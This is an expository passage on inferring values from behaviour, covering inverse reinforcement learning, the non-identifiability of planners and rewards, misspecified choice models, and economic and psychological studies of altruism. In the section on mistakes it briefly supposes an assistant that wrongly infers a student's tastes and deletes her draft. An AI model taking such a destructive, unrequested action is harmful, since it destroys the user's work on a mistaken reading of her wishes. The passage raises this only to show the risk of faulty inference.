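If nobody crosses in ten walks with 6 steps added, the observer can rule out a dislike worth 3 steps. But walkers with a dislike worth 10 steps would produce the same result 92 per cent of the time. Adding 13 steps would make those walkers cross, but not walkers with a dislike worth 20. However many steps the observer adds, walkers with a large enough dislike would still be expected not to cross. More walks with the same number of added steps would help a little, because even a strong dislike allows an occasional crossing, but no finite number of walks could rule out every possible dislike.

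The test can therefore show that a rule holds for forgone rewards up to a certain size, but not that it is absolute. This may be enough for an observer who only wants to predict behaviour within the range of rewards she has tested. Relying on the rule is riskier when an agent could gain far more by breaking it than it could in any test.

A single deliberate crossing would disprove an absolute rule. The walker may still have a rule with an exception, such as "keep off the grass unless someone is hurt", rather than be weighing the lawn against the length of the detour. To check, the observer could compare her response to a longer detour with her response to a child who has fallen on the lawn. If she keeps off the grass however long the detour but runs to the child, she is probably following a rule with an exception.

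A walker who never crosses the lawn, however long the detour, may be following a rule, but a fence would produce the same behavior. To distinguish the two, the observer could announce that the lawn is open to everyone and leave the distances unchanged. A walker who then starts crossing was probably responding to the prohibition, though perhaps out of fear of a fine rather than respect for the rule. One who still goes round may dislike walking on grass or be unable to get through.

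Observers can also choose which situations to test. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses where a demonstration should start and end to learn as much as possible about the constraints. For the lawn, this might mean asking people to walk between two points on opposite sides, where crossing would save the most steps. Such choices help locate the forbidden area, while varying how much people give up by not crossing it shows how firmly they avoid it.

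## Forgone reward as a mistake

A walker may also go round the lawn because she doesn't know that crossing it leads to the door. She gives up the shorter route even though no rule stops her and she has nothing against grass. Other agents know about an option but misjudge it, or judge it correctly and then give in to temptation.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull one with more peanuts, but she notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

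Suppose the dull packet is worth $2 more to her and she doesn't care about packaging. A learner that assumes softmax choice with β = 1 would expect someone with these values to buy the flashy packet 12 per cent of the time. The chance of her buying it on ten visits out of ten would be less than one in a billion, so if she does, the learner infers that the packaging is worth more than $2 to her. Softmax allows for occasional slips, but she makes the same mistake every time, so more visits make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

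Misjudgements can also mislead a system that learns values from choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A learner that allows only for random noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that wrongly attributes her lateness to impatience for immediate pleasures may infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that relied on this inference could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

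*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values, because the person is giving in to temptation.

### Planners and rewards

An observer who allows for mistakes has to infer both the agent's reward function and its *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They count any such procedure as a planner, however bad it is. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy if applying p to R produces it.

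Suppose an agent always gives up 10 points so that its partner gets 20. All the pairs in this table explain what it does:

| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | Own points + 0.6 × partner's points | Generous |
| Chooses the worst option | −(own points + 0.6 × partner's points) | Would rather keep the points, and always does the opposite |
| Confuses the two buttons | Own points | Selfish but mistaken |
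| Gives, whatever the reward function | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Chooses the best option | 1 for whatever it does, 0 for anything else | Wants to act exactly as it acts |

The same trick works for any policy and any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and follows the policy.

Observing the agent in more environments can separate rewards that differ only by potential shaping, but it can't distinguish an agent that chooses the best option under R from one that chooses the worst option under −R, because the two act the same way in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy.

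Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does for the agent, the helper's loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the agent's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

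Suppose the shortest program for the agent's policy has 10,000 lines. Any pair of planner and reward function that explains the policy can also generate it, by applying the planner to the reward function. If that step takes 10 lines, no pair can be shorter than 9,990 lines. The pair with a zero reward and the planner "follow this policy regardless" takes 10,000 lines for the policy and a few more to package it, so it is nearly as short as any pair can be. The pair that rewards the agent for whatever it does is also nearly that short. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish R from −R either.

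Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a pair people would find reasonable is considerably longer than these absurd ones. They don't prove this, but they argue that such a pair would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so a reasonable pair would contain information that the policy does not.

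The shortest program for a person's policy might well combine goals with a way of pursuing them, because that is how the person produces the behaviour. Finding this program would then be real progress, but someone would still have to decide which parts of it were goals and which were errors, and its length would not settle that.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, since that planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the extreme pairs, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly. Measured complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is written as the single character 0, but only if they already knew which pair was right.

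### Assumptions and other evidence

People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs.

Shah and colleagues tried several such assumptions. One is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always chose the worst option would do that too. Adding the assumption that people are close to optimal excludes that person, but not someone who wants to do whatever she does, since she is optimal by her own standard. Such a person could not exist in the tests that Shah and colleagues ran, because rewards depended only on where an agent was, not on what it did. Shah and colleagues also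 tried assuming that the observer knows what a person wants in some tasks and can learn from those how the person plans.

Knowledge of human psychology makes such assumptions more realistic. People often overlook options and underestimate how long work will take, but they rarely try to lose. But psychologists did not learn this from behaviour alone. To call the student's late paper a mistake, they must assume she wanted to meet the deadline.

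An observer might also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a full house and can lose only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. Her opponent has been playing very confidently, but she calls. She may want his money and think she will win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he will because he seems so confident. The call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

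If the player were a program, its code could settle the matter. One version would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50 per cent, while the other would estimate the chance from the opponent's behaviour and call if it was below 50 per cent. The observer would still have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represented that chance, and the variables in a brain are not labelled.

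Asking the player is easier, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed what people said about their values.

### A donut shop on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues built two kinds of error, false beliefs and temptation, into a model of how people plan. They represent temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*: a reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the agent would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, but then takes the $100 when the 30th day arrives.

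The main example, simplified here, is a walk to lunch. Donuts are worth 10 to the walker and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 20. There are two identical donut shops, and the shortest route to the cafe passes the farther one.

| Plan | Steps | Value at the start, with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Farther donut shop | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Cafe, passing the farther donut shop | 9 | 20/10 = 2.00 |
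| Cafe, avoiding both donut shops | 10 | 20/11 = 1.82 |

Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route. When she is one step from the donut shop, the donuts count for 10/2 = 5 and the cafe, still four steps away, for 20/5 = 4, so she goes in and has donuts. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows that she would stop for donuts on the shortest route, so she takes the longer one and reaches the cafe.

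A learner that assumes people choose near-optimally can't explain either walk well. If Alice wanted donuts, she should have gone to the nearer shop, so the learner has to infer that she prefers the farther one or that she chooses erratically. It may infer from Beth's extra step that she likes long walks.

Beth might instead have been heading for a noodle shop on her route, not knowing that it was closed. Evans and colleagues' model calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise is. They also asked 71 people to explain one of the two walks in their own words. For each walk, the people and the model agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. One reason is that temptation explains a walk only for a narrow range of values. With the numbers above, it explains Alice's walk only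 if the cafe is worth between 16.7 and 25. If the cafe were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted.

Another 120 people had seen earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the cafe, and knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw one agent make three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe. A model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the participants thought it did. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the participants split only 27 to 23 and the share of people who hold an opinion is not a probability. Still, far fewer would have named the cafe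 if people assumed that an agent values most what it chooses most often. Evans and colleagues had no true preference to check the answers against, and they suggest finding a better standard than human judgement.

### Options the agent never considered

The shopper chose reasonably among the packets she noticed, but the robot was wrong about her *choice set*, the options she was choosing from. Freedman and colleagues found that the damage from this kind of error depends on how the real choice set differs from the one the robot assumes.

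In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person values. Suppose the shopper notices only a $6 packet and a $5 packet, and buys the $5 one to save money. A robot that thinks she was choosing among packets at $5, $4 and $3 sees her buy the most expensive one, and infers that she likes paying more.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on simulated people and robots crossing grids that contained lava. They measured how much true reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set. When the sets overlapped only partly and the person didn't have the best option, which is when a complete reversal can happen, the average loss was 2.06. When the robot's set contained all the person's options and some others, including the best one, the average loss was 0.23. When the sets overlapped partly but both included the best option, it was about zero. The median loss was zero in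 every case and the largest loss was 24.7, so a few large losses account for most of the average.

Errors about the choice set can cancel out if the person would choose the same option from the real set and the set the robot assumes. A robot that assumes too many options then gains as much on average as one that assumes too few loses, so the expected loss is zero if both errors are equally likely. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes reversals less likely. That would not help the shopper, whose robot went wrong by assuming she had seen every packet.

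### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from demonstrations instead of choosing a particular bias in advance. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids: an optimal one, five with biases such as impatience or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each that chose actions by softmax. They used a neural network as the planner, inferred rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

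| Approach | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal | Optimal with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choice | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Assume softmax choice | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
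| Assume near-optimal choice, with exact planning instead of a network | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But without an optimal planner to start from, or tasks with known rewards, the inferred rewards were almost useless. The version with neither still predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions when the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, but the reward function was a poor guide to what the demonstrator wanted.

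Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning usually did much better. With noisy demonstrators, exact planning often failed badly because it made the wrong assumption. Its overall average was lower than that of either successful learning method.

### Which wrong models do harm

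Every practical model of human choice is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors matter when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes softmax choice will identify the best policies even if the agent's exact probabilities don't follow the softmax formula, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

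Suppose someone likes the cafe best, noodles second and donuts least, but chooses the cafe 50 per cent of the time, donuts 30 per cent and noodles 20 per cent. A softmax learner will correctly infer that the cafe is best, but will rank donuts above noodles. If the cafe closes, the learner will recommend donuts. The learner can get the whole ranking of policies right only if the agent follows softmax choice exactly, though the learner's value for β may be wrong.

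The wrong β changed the estimated worth of sharing in the detour game only because the learner took it as given that each step was worth −1 point. If it had also inferred the value of a step, from demonstrations with detours of several lengths, the wrong β would have multiplied both values by the same factor, and sharing would still have been worth the same number of steps. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise shows that the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. It also finds that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about their task, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own mistaken reward. This result holds only if a reward close to the true one explains the behaviour, and no such reward explains the shopper's choice of peanuts.

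According to Skalse and Abate, the assumption of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no errors. They also prove that nearly every model of choice can mislead a learner that has the wrong discount factor γ or is wrong about what actions lead to.

The problem with γ comes from potential shaping, whose gains and losses cancel only at the γ used to calculate them. Suppose the learner assumes γ is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. The learner can't distinguish the true reward from a shaped one that gives some state a potential of 100. But under the shaped reward, an agent with a γ of 0.9 gains 50 by entering that state and loses 0.9 × 100 = 90 by leaving it one step later, so it has a reason to avoid the state.

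An agent's false beliefs can create the same mismatch. If someone plans her route without knowing that the noodle shop is closed, a learner that assumes she knows will model her choices incorrectly.

Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ to do little harm, but left the question open. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and concludes that very mild errors in the model of choice can cause very large errors in the reward. These results concern the worst case, so an observer who can rule out most reward functions in advance may do better. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results could then no longer hold.

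### When mistakes reveal more

If the observer knows how an agent goes wrong, the agent's mistakes can be useful evidence. An agent that always took the shortest route to the meal it valued more would go to the cafe whether the cafe was worth 11 or 100. But if the observer knows that donuts are worth 10 to Beth and that k is 1, her detour shows that the cafe is worth between about 18.3 and 25 to her. Below that range she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above it she could have trusted herself on the shorter route.

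*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect in simulations. It simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and calculated how much an ideal observer could learn from their behaviour. In small random environments, seven of the eight, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

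In a driving task, the observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and otherwise merged into the traffic. Watching her gave the observer about half the information it needed.

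The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisy, it could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming noise. All the people were simulated, because the researchers had no independent way to find out what real people wanted.

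### Work since 2025

Recent research still relies on assumptions, but some of them are more flexible than before. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, which can be suboptimal in any way. Like the more successful of Shah and colleagues' methods, it needs training examples with known rewards.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in estimating the agent's policy from errors in the assumed model of choice. A learner that estimates the policy well but assumes the wrong model still arrives at a definite reward function, which may not be the agent's own. More data would improve a poor policy estimate but would not correct the wrong model.

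A robot can also ask for better evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who overlook some features of a task while demonstrating it. Its learner has a separate β for each feature, so the same demonstration can count as strong evidence about one feature and weak evidence about another. When the demonstrations reveal too little about a feature, the robot asks the person to focus on it and demonstrate again. The shopper's robot could ask her to compare prices and then choose. If she switched to the dull packet, the robot would have reason to think she had never been paying for the packaging.

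Some agents make fewer mistakes as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches an agent that is still learning to act well. They assume either that the agent's average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, or that its behaviour approaches softmax choice over time. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the agent's reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. If contributions in public-goods games fall because confused players are learning how to earn more, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin argue, the later rounds are better evidence of what the players want, and an observer who gave every round equal weight would overestimate their generosity.

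## Whether trade-offs reveal values or only behaviour

Two people each give up 10 points every time so that a partner gets 20. One wants the partner to have the points, and the other wants to avoid looking mean. Neither is making a mistake, and as long as the partner knows who decided, an observer will estimate the same λ for both. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the two givers differ in anything beyond what they would do in other situations. Experimenters have tried to create those situations by keeping the sacrifice the same and changing the reasons for making it.

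### Preferences as patterns in choice

Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice still has defenders. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued for a particularly strict version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, the philosophers Dietrich and List (2016) divide Gul and Pesendorfer's position into three claims: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory; two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity, without modelling what goes on in the mind.

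The main argument for this position is that economists have records of what people bought, sold and gave away, but not of what they felt. Noahpinion (2015), an economics blog, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as writing that a person's aversion to risk "can only be revealed through choice behavior", not through a physiological examination. The same would apply to λ, because a brain scan might show that someone enjoys giving, but only her choices show how many points she will give up.

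Under the second claim, a theory of choice can still distinguish the two givers, because they would choose differently if the partner could never find out who had decided. Gul and Pesendorfer's position excludes only differences that no choice could show.

In *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh argues that ignoring motives can improve an explanation when different psychological mechanisms produce the same pattern of choice. For example, if donations rise after a government makes them tax-deductible, some donors may be giving out of pity and others on their accountants' advice. Both groups tend to give more when giving costs less, and that shared tendency explains the rise better than either motive does.

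### Preferences as states of mind

Beliefs make it hard to reduce preferences to choices. *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (Guala, 2019) gives an example in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so they make the same choice despite opposite preferences. An observer can't infer Tony's preferences from his choice without knowing something about his beliefs, or his beliefs without knowing something about his preferences. Economists can add beliefs to the theory, as Guala recommends, but beliefs are the kind of mental state that a strict behaviourist wanted to avoid.

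Hausman (2023) concludes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that human preferences are mental states too. He argues that a preference is a person's ranking of alternatives as she understands them, and that it reflects everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. This ranking and her beliefs together cause her choices.

Hausman adds that people need preferences about things they never get to choose. Suppose one player can hand money to another, who then decides whether to send some back. The first player has to consider how much she would mind getting nothing back, although only the second player can choose that outcome. Similarly, people vote according to who they want to win, although no single voter picks the winner.

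Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends revealed preference, replies that economists can describe the options as the agent sees them. On that description, Tony chooses Bella Napoli from a list that doesn't include Vesuvio. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent would no longer be making the same choice, and that nobody could tell the two choices apart by watching. Economists could also define preferences as what people would choose, rather than what they have chosen. But in Hausman's view, a tendency to choose toast when one believes that toast and bran flakes are both available is already a mental preference. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues against Hausman that economists don't need an explicit definition of preferences.

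Dietrich and List defend treating mental states as real by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists infer particles from traces in a cloud chamber, and archaeologists use broken pots to learn how people lived. Neither group thinks its theories are only about the traces or the pots. The best theories of decision-making include something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs, so Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat these as real unless they have reason to doubt the theories.

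Dietrich and List discuss an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples takes the medium one when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large one is gone, she takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone produces both choices. She may be following a rule of politeness, seeking her hosts' approval, or expressing a preference about apples in context, such as not wanting the biggest one on offer. To gather further evidence, they would ask her or find situations in which the explanations predict different choices.

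Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the second method, because watching the guest eat alone provides more choice data. They would object only to treating her answer as evidence. That objection seems too strict. The guest may lie about her reasons, but she may also choose an apple to create a false impression, and an observer can check either the answer or the choice against what she does later.

Even if preferences are mental, finding one does not identify a value. A preference in Hausman's sense is a ranking that combines all of a person's motives. A giver who wants her partner to have the points and one who fears looking mean both rank giving above keeping, so they have the same preference.

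### Values as dispositions

Guala rejects the choice between treating preferences as behaviour and treating them as mental states. He argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. A committee can therefore have a preference without having a mind of its own. Hausman accepts this point and limits his own account to human preferences.

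Values might be dispositions. On this view, valuing a partner's welfare means having a stable tendency to promote it under many conditions, including when nobody is watching and when helping takes an unfamiliar form. A broader version also includes thoughts and feelings, so someone who valued her partner's welfare would be pleased if he won points without her help.

On this view a single gift is weak evidence of a value, because it shows what someone did under only one set of conditions. The view also allows concern to come in degrees, since one person's may survive more changes in conditions than another's. But deciding which changes matter takes a judgement about motives. Someone who helps her friends except when there is a wasp in the room still cares about them, while someone who helps except when her friends can't find out may not, even though each has only one exception.

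### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, challenged the assumption that people choose what is best for them, even when that includes their feelings about others. He distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing that others are being tortured makes you ill, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, compared both with narrow self-interest, in which a person's welfare depends only on the goods she herself enjoys.

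Sympathy fits easily into the formula for λ. The partner's 20 points make the giver feel better off than the 10 points she gave up would have. Sen considers such behaviour egoistic in an important sense, because the giver gains from the other person's gain. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", because a person chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another she could have chosen.

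Economists had used one preference ranking both to describe what a person chooses and to measure how well off she is. The ranking can't do both when someone acts from commitment and chooses an option that leaves her worse off. Her choices then reveal her preferences only if "preference" means what she chooses, and preferences in that sense don't show what makes her better off.

Sen illustrates the distinction with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. The reply is fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, enjoying his friend's pleasure in the large one. But if he would have made the same choice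 out of commitment to good manners, he wanted the large apple all along and has a reason to be annoyed.

An act done from commitment may also happen to be best for the person who does it. Sen allows for this by asking whether the person would have made the same choice in at least one situation where it was not best for them. An observer can't tell that from a single choice.

Sen later went further, arguing in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. In one of his later examples, an airline passenger is enjoying the sun in her window seat when the man beside her asks her to pull down the blind so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is a waste of his time, but agrees. An observer who inferred a high λ from this would be wrong to predict that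 she would buy him the next version of the game.

Hausman replies that preference does not mean personal benefit. Someone can prefer that a party win control of the US Senate while rightly believing that the result won't affect her interests. If the passenger's ranking includes her sense of what she owes a neighbour, then she prefers to pull down the blind, and her choice reveals that preference. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), the philosopher Philip Pettit made the related objection that someone who acts intentionally must be pursuing some goal of her own, even if that goal is to accommodate another person.

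On both replies, an observer can still infer a preference from the choice, but the conclusion is less informative. The observer learns that the passenger would rather have the blind down, all things considered, but not whether the passenger cares about her neighbour's enjoyment or about good manners.

### Values held for the sake of other values

A learned reward function can leave out a person's motives. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a utility function can represent how much more someone wants A than B, but not that she wants A because it leads to B. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A program using inverse reinforcement learning might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for inferring that she also wants to avoid the flu in other ways.

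De Font-Reaulx uses "value" broadly, for anything a person wants, including means to other ends. He proposes calculating how much she values an outcome in two parts:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other outcomes she values

Suppose being free of the flu is worth 100 to Miriam and having it is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Her expected value is 90 with the vaccine and 60 without it, so vaccination is worth 30 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, that value falls to zero. Someone who enjoyed being vaccinated for its own sake would still want the vaccine.

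These connections could help a program predict attitudes that nobody has demonstrated. De Font-Reaulx has never had to flee a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows he values his health can guess he would not want one there. He argues that a program could predict attitudes towards unprecedented catastrophes in the same way, provided it knows what a person cares about more fundamentally and what she believes would threaten it.

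De Font-Reaulx's criticism of IRL is strongest when the learner cannot represent the flu. Standard IRL does distinguish the reward of a state from the future reward it leads to, so a learner that could represent the flu could attach the reward to staying healthy and treat vaccination as a means. But Miriam's trip to the clinic is consistent with valuing either vaccination itself or health, just as sharing an onion could reflect a liking for the bridge or for the partner's soup. De Font-Reaulx recommends models that represent people's beliefs about what leads to what. These would let a learner represent the difference, but it would still need evidence to decide which explanation was right.

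Someone may help a suffering person because she wants that person's suffering to end, or as a means of ending her own discomfort at the sight of it. Helping normally achieves both, so to learn which goal motivates people, experimenters have to give them a way to achieve one without the other.

### Offering an easy escape

In the first experiment of *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch what they thought was live video of a woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks. Elaine was due to go through up to ten trials and was plainly finding the shocks hard to bear. After the second trial, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

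Half the students knew they would watch only two trials, so they could leave if they refused to take the shocks. The other half expected to keep watching. Batson and colleagues expected students to feel more empathy for someone like themselves, so they told half of each group that Elaine's interests and values were similar to their own, and told the rest that she was very different. The table shows how many students volunteered to take the shocks.

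| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Taking Elaine's place meant the same sacrifice in every group. A student who wanted only to end her own discomfort should have left when leaving was easy. Most of those who thought Elaine was different from them did leave, but most of those who thought she was similar offered to help. Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one student.

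Batson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 48 students, using a placebo to influence how participants interpreted their feelings. When escape was easy, 83 per cent of those who felt mainly empathy volunteered, compared with 33 per cent of those who felt mainly distress.

A student who can easily leave the room may still help to avoid feeling guilty or to cheer herself up, so an easy exit doesn't remove every selfish reason to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the second motive in *Empathy-Based Helping: Is It Selflessly or Selfishly Motivated?* (1987). When participants thought a drug was temporarily keeping their mood from changing, so helping couldn't improve it, those with more empathy no longer helped more than the others. In response, Batson and colleagues reported in *Negative-State Relief and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1989) that empathic participants kept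 helping even when they expected their mood to improve anyway.

In *Altruism or Psychological Escape* (2009), Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested whether people who feel empathy help in order to escape unpleasant memories of the person in need. They led some participants to believe that they would soon forget that person. Empathy still increased helping among these participants, so escaping unpleasant memories is a poor explanation. The result doesn't rule out that they helped to avoid the guilt they would feel at the moment of refusing.

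The early experiments were small, and a standard way to induce empathy, asking people to imagine how someone felt, proved less effective than researchers assumed. *Digital Altruists* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) reports a large preregistered online experiment in which this instruction did not clearly increase empathy compared with no instructions, while asking people to stay objective reduced it. People who felt more empathic concern offered better support, and neither their own distress nor a sense of overlap with the other person explained this. That fits Batson's theory, but a correlation between a feeling and helping can't by itself show what the helper was aiming at.

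### Paying to leave unseen

In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had participants decide how to divide $10 with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave the game. If they left, the stranger would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game.

No value of λ makes this exit the best option. Someone indifferent to the stranger does better by staying and keeping all $10, while someone who cares even slightly does better by staying, keeping $9 and giving $1. Yet 11 of 40 participants took the exit in the first study, as did 9 of 21 in the main condition of the second.

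In another condition, the stranger would never learn about the game whatever the participant decided, and any money would arrive without an explanation. Only 1 of 24 participants paid to leave. Those who paid $1 to leave in the main condition evidently did so to keep the stranger from learning about the game. They were not simply accepting whatever the experimenters offered, since the exit was available in both conditions.

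Dana, Cain and Dawes conclude that giving often reflects a wish not to violate other people's expectations, rather than concern for their welfare. But a person might also leave the game to spare the stranger disappointment. She would be concerned about his feelings, though not about his money, and a formula that included only payoffs would miss that concern. The results also do not explain why most participants stayed in the game.

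Other researchers have found that people will pay to avoid the game. In *Is Generosity Involuntary?* (2007), Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson asked participants how little they would accept to leave, and the average was 82 per cent of the amount they had to divide. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier found similar avoidance outside the laboratory, in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). They told some households in advance when a fundraiser would visit and gave them a box to tick to decline. This reduced giving by 28 to 42 per cent, mainly by reducing donations under $10. An observer who counted those small gifts would have overestimated how much people cared about the charity.

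### Choosing not to know

Someone can also play the game but avoid learning how her choice affects the other person. In the basic version of an experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), each participant chose between $6 for herself with $1 for another person, and $5 for each. Fourteen of 19 (74 per cent) chose the equal split, giving up $1 so that the other person gained $4.

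In a second version, participants knew their own payoffs but not the other person's. The other person's two payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the basic version or swapped, which made the $6 option better for him too. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but only 18 of 32 did. Among the 16 whose payoffs matched the basic version, only 6 (38 per cent) chose the equal split.

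The λ formula doesn't predict this. Choosing the equal split in the basic version implies a λ of at least 0.25. A participant who takes the $6 without looking gives the other person $3 on average, so that choice is worth 6 + 3λ to her. If she looks first and then picks the option that is better for him, she averages $5.50 and he always gets $5, so looking is worth 5.5 + 5λ. Looking is better whenever λ is above 0.25, so nearly everyone who would share in the basic version should look.

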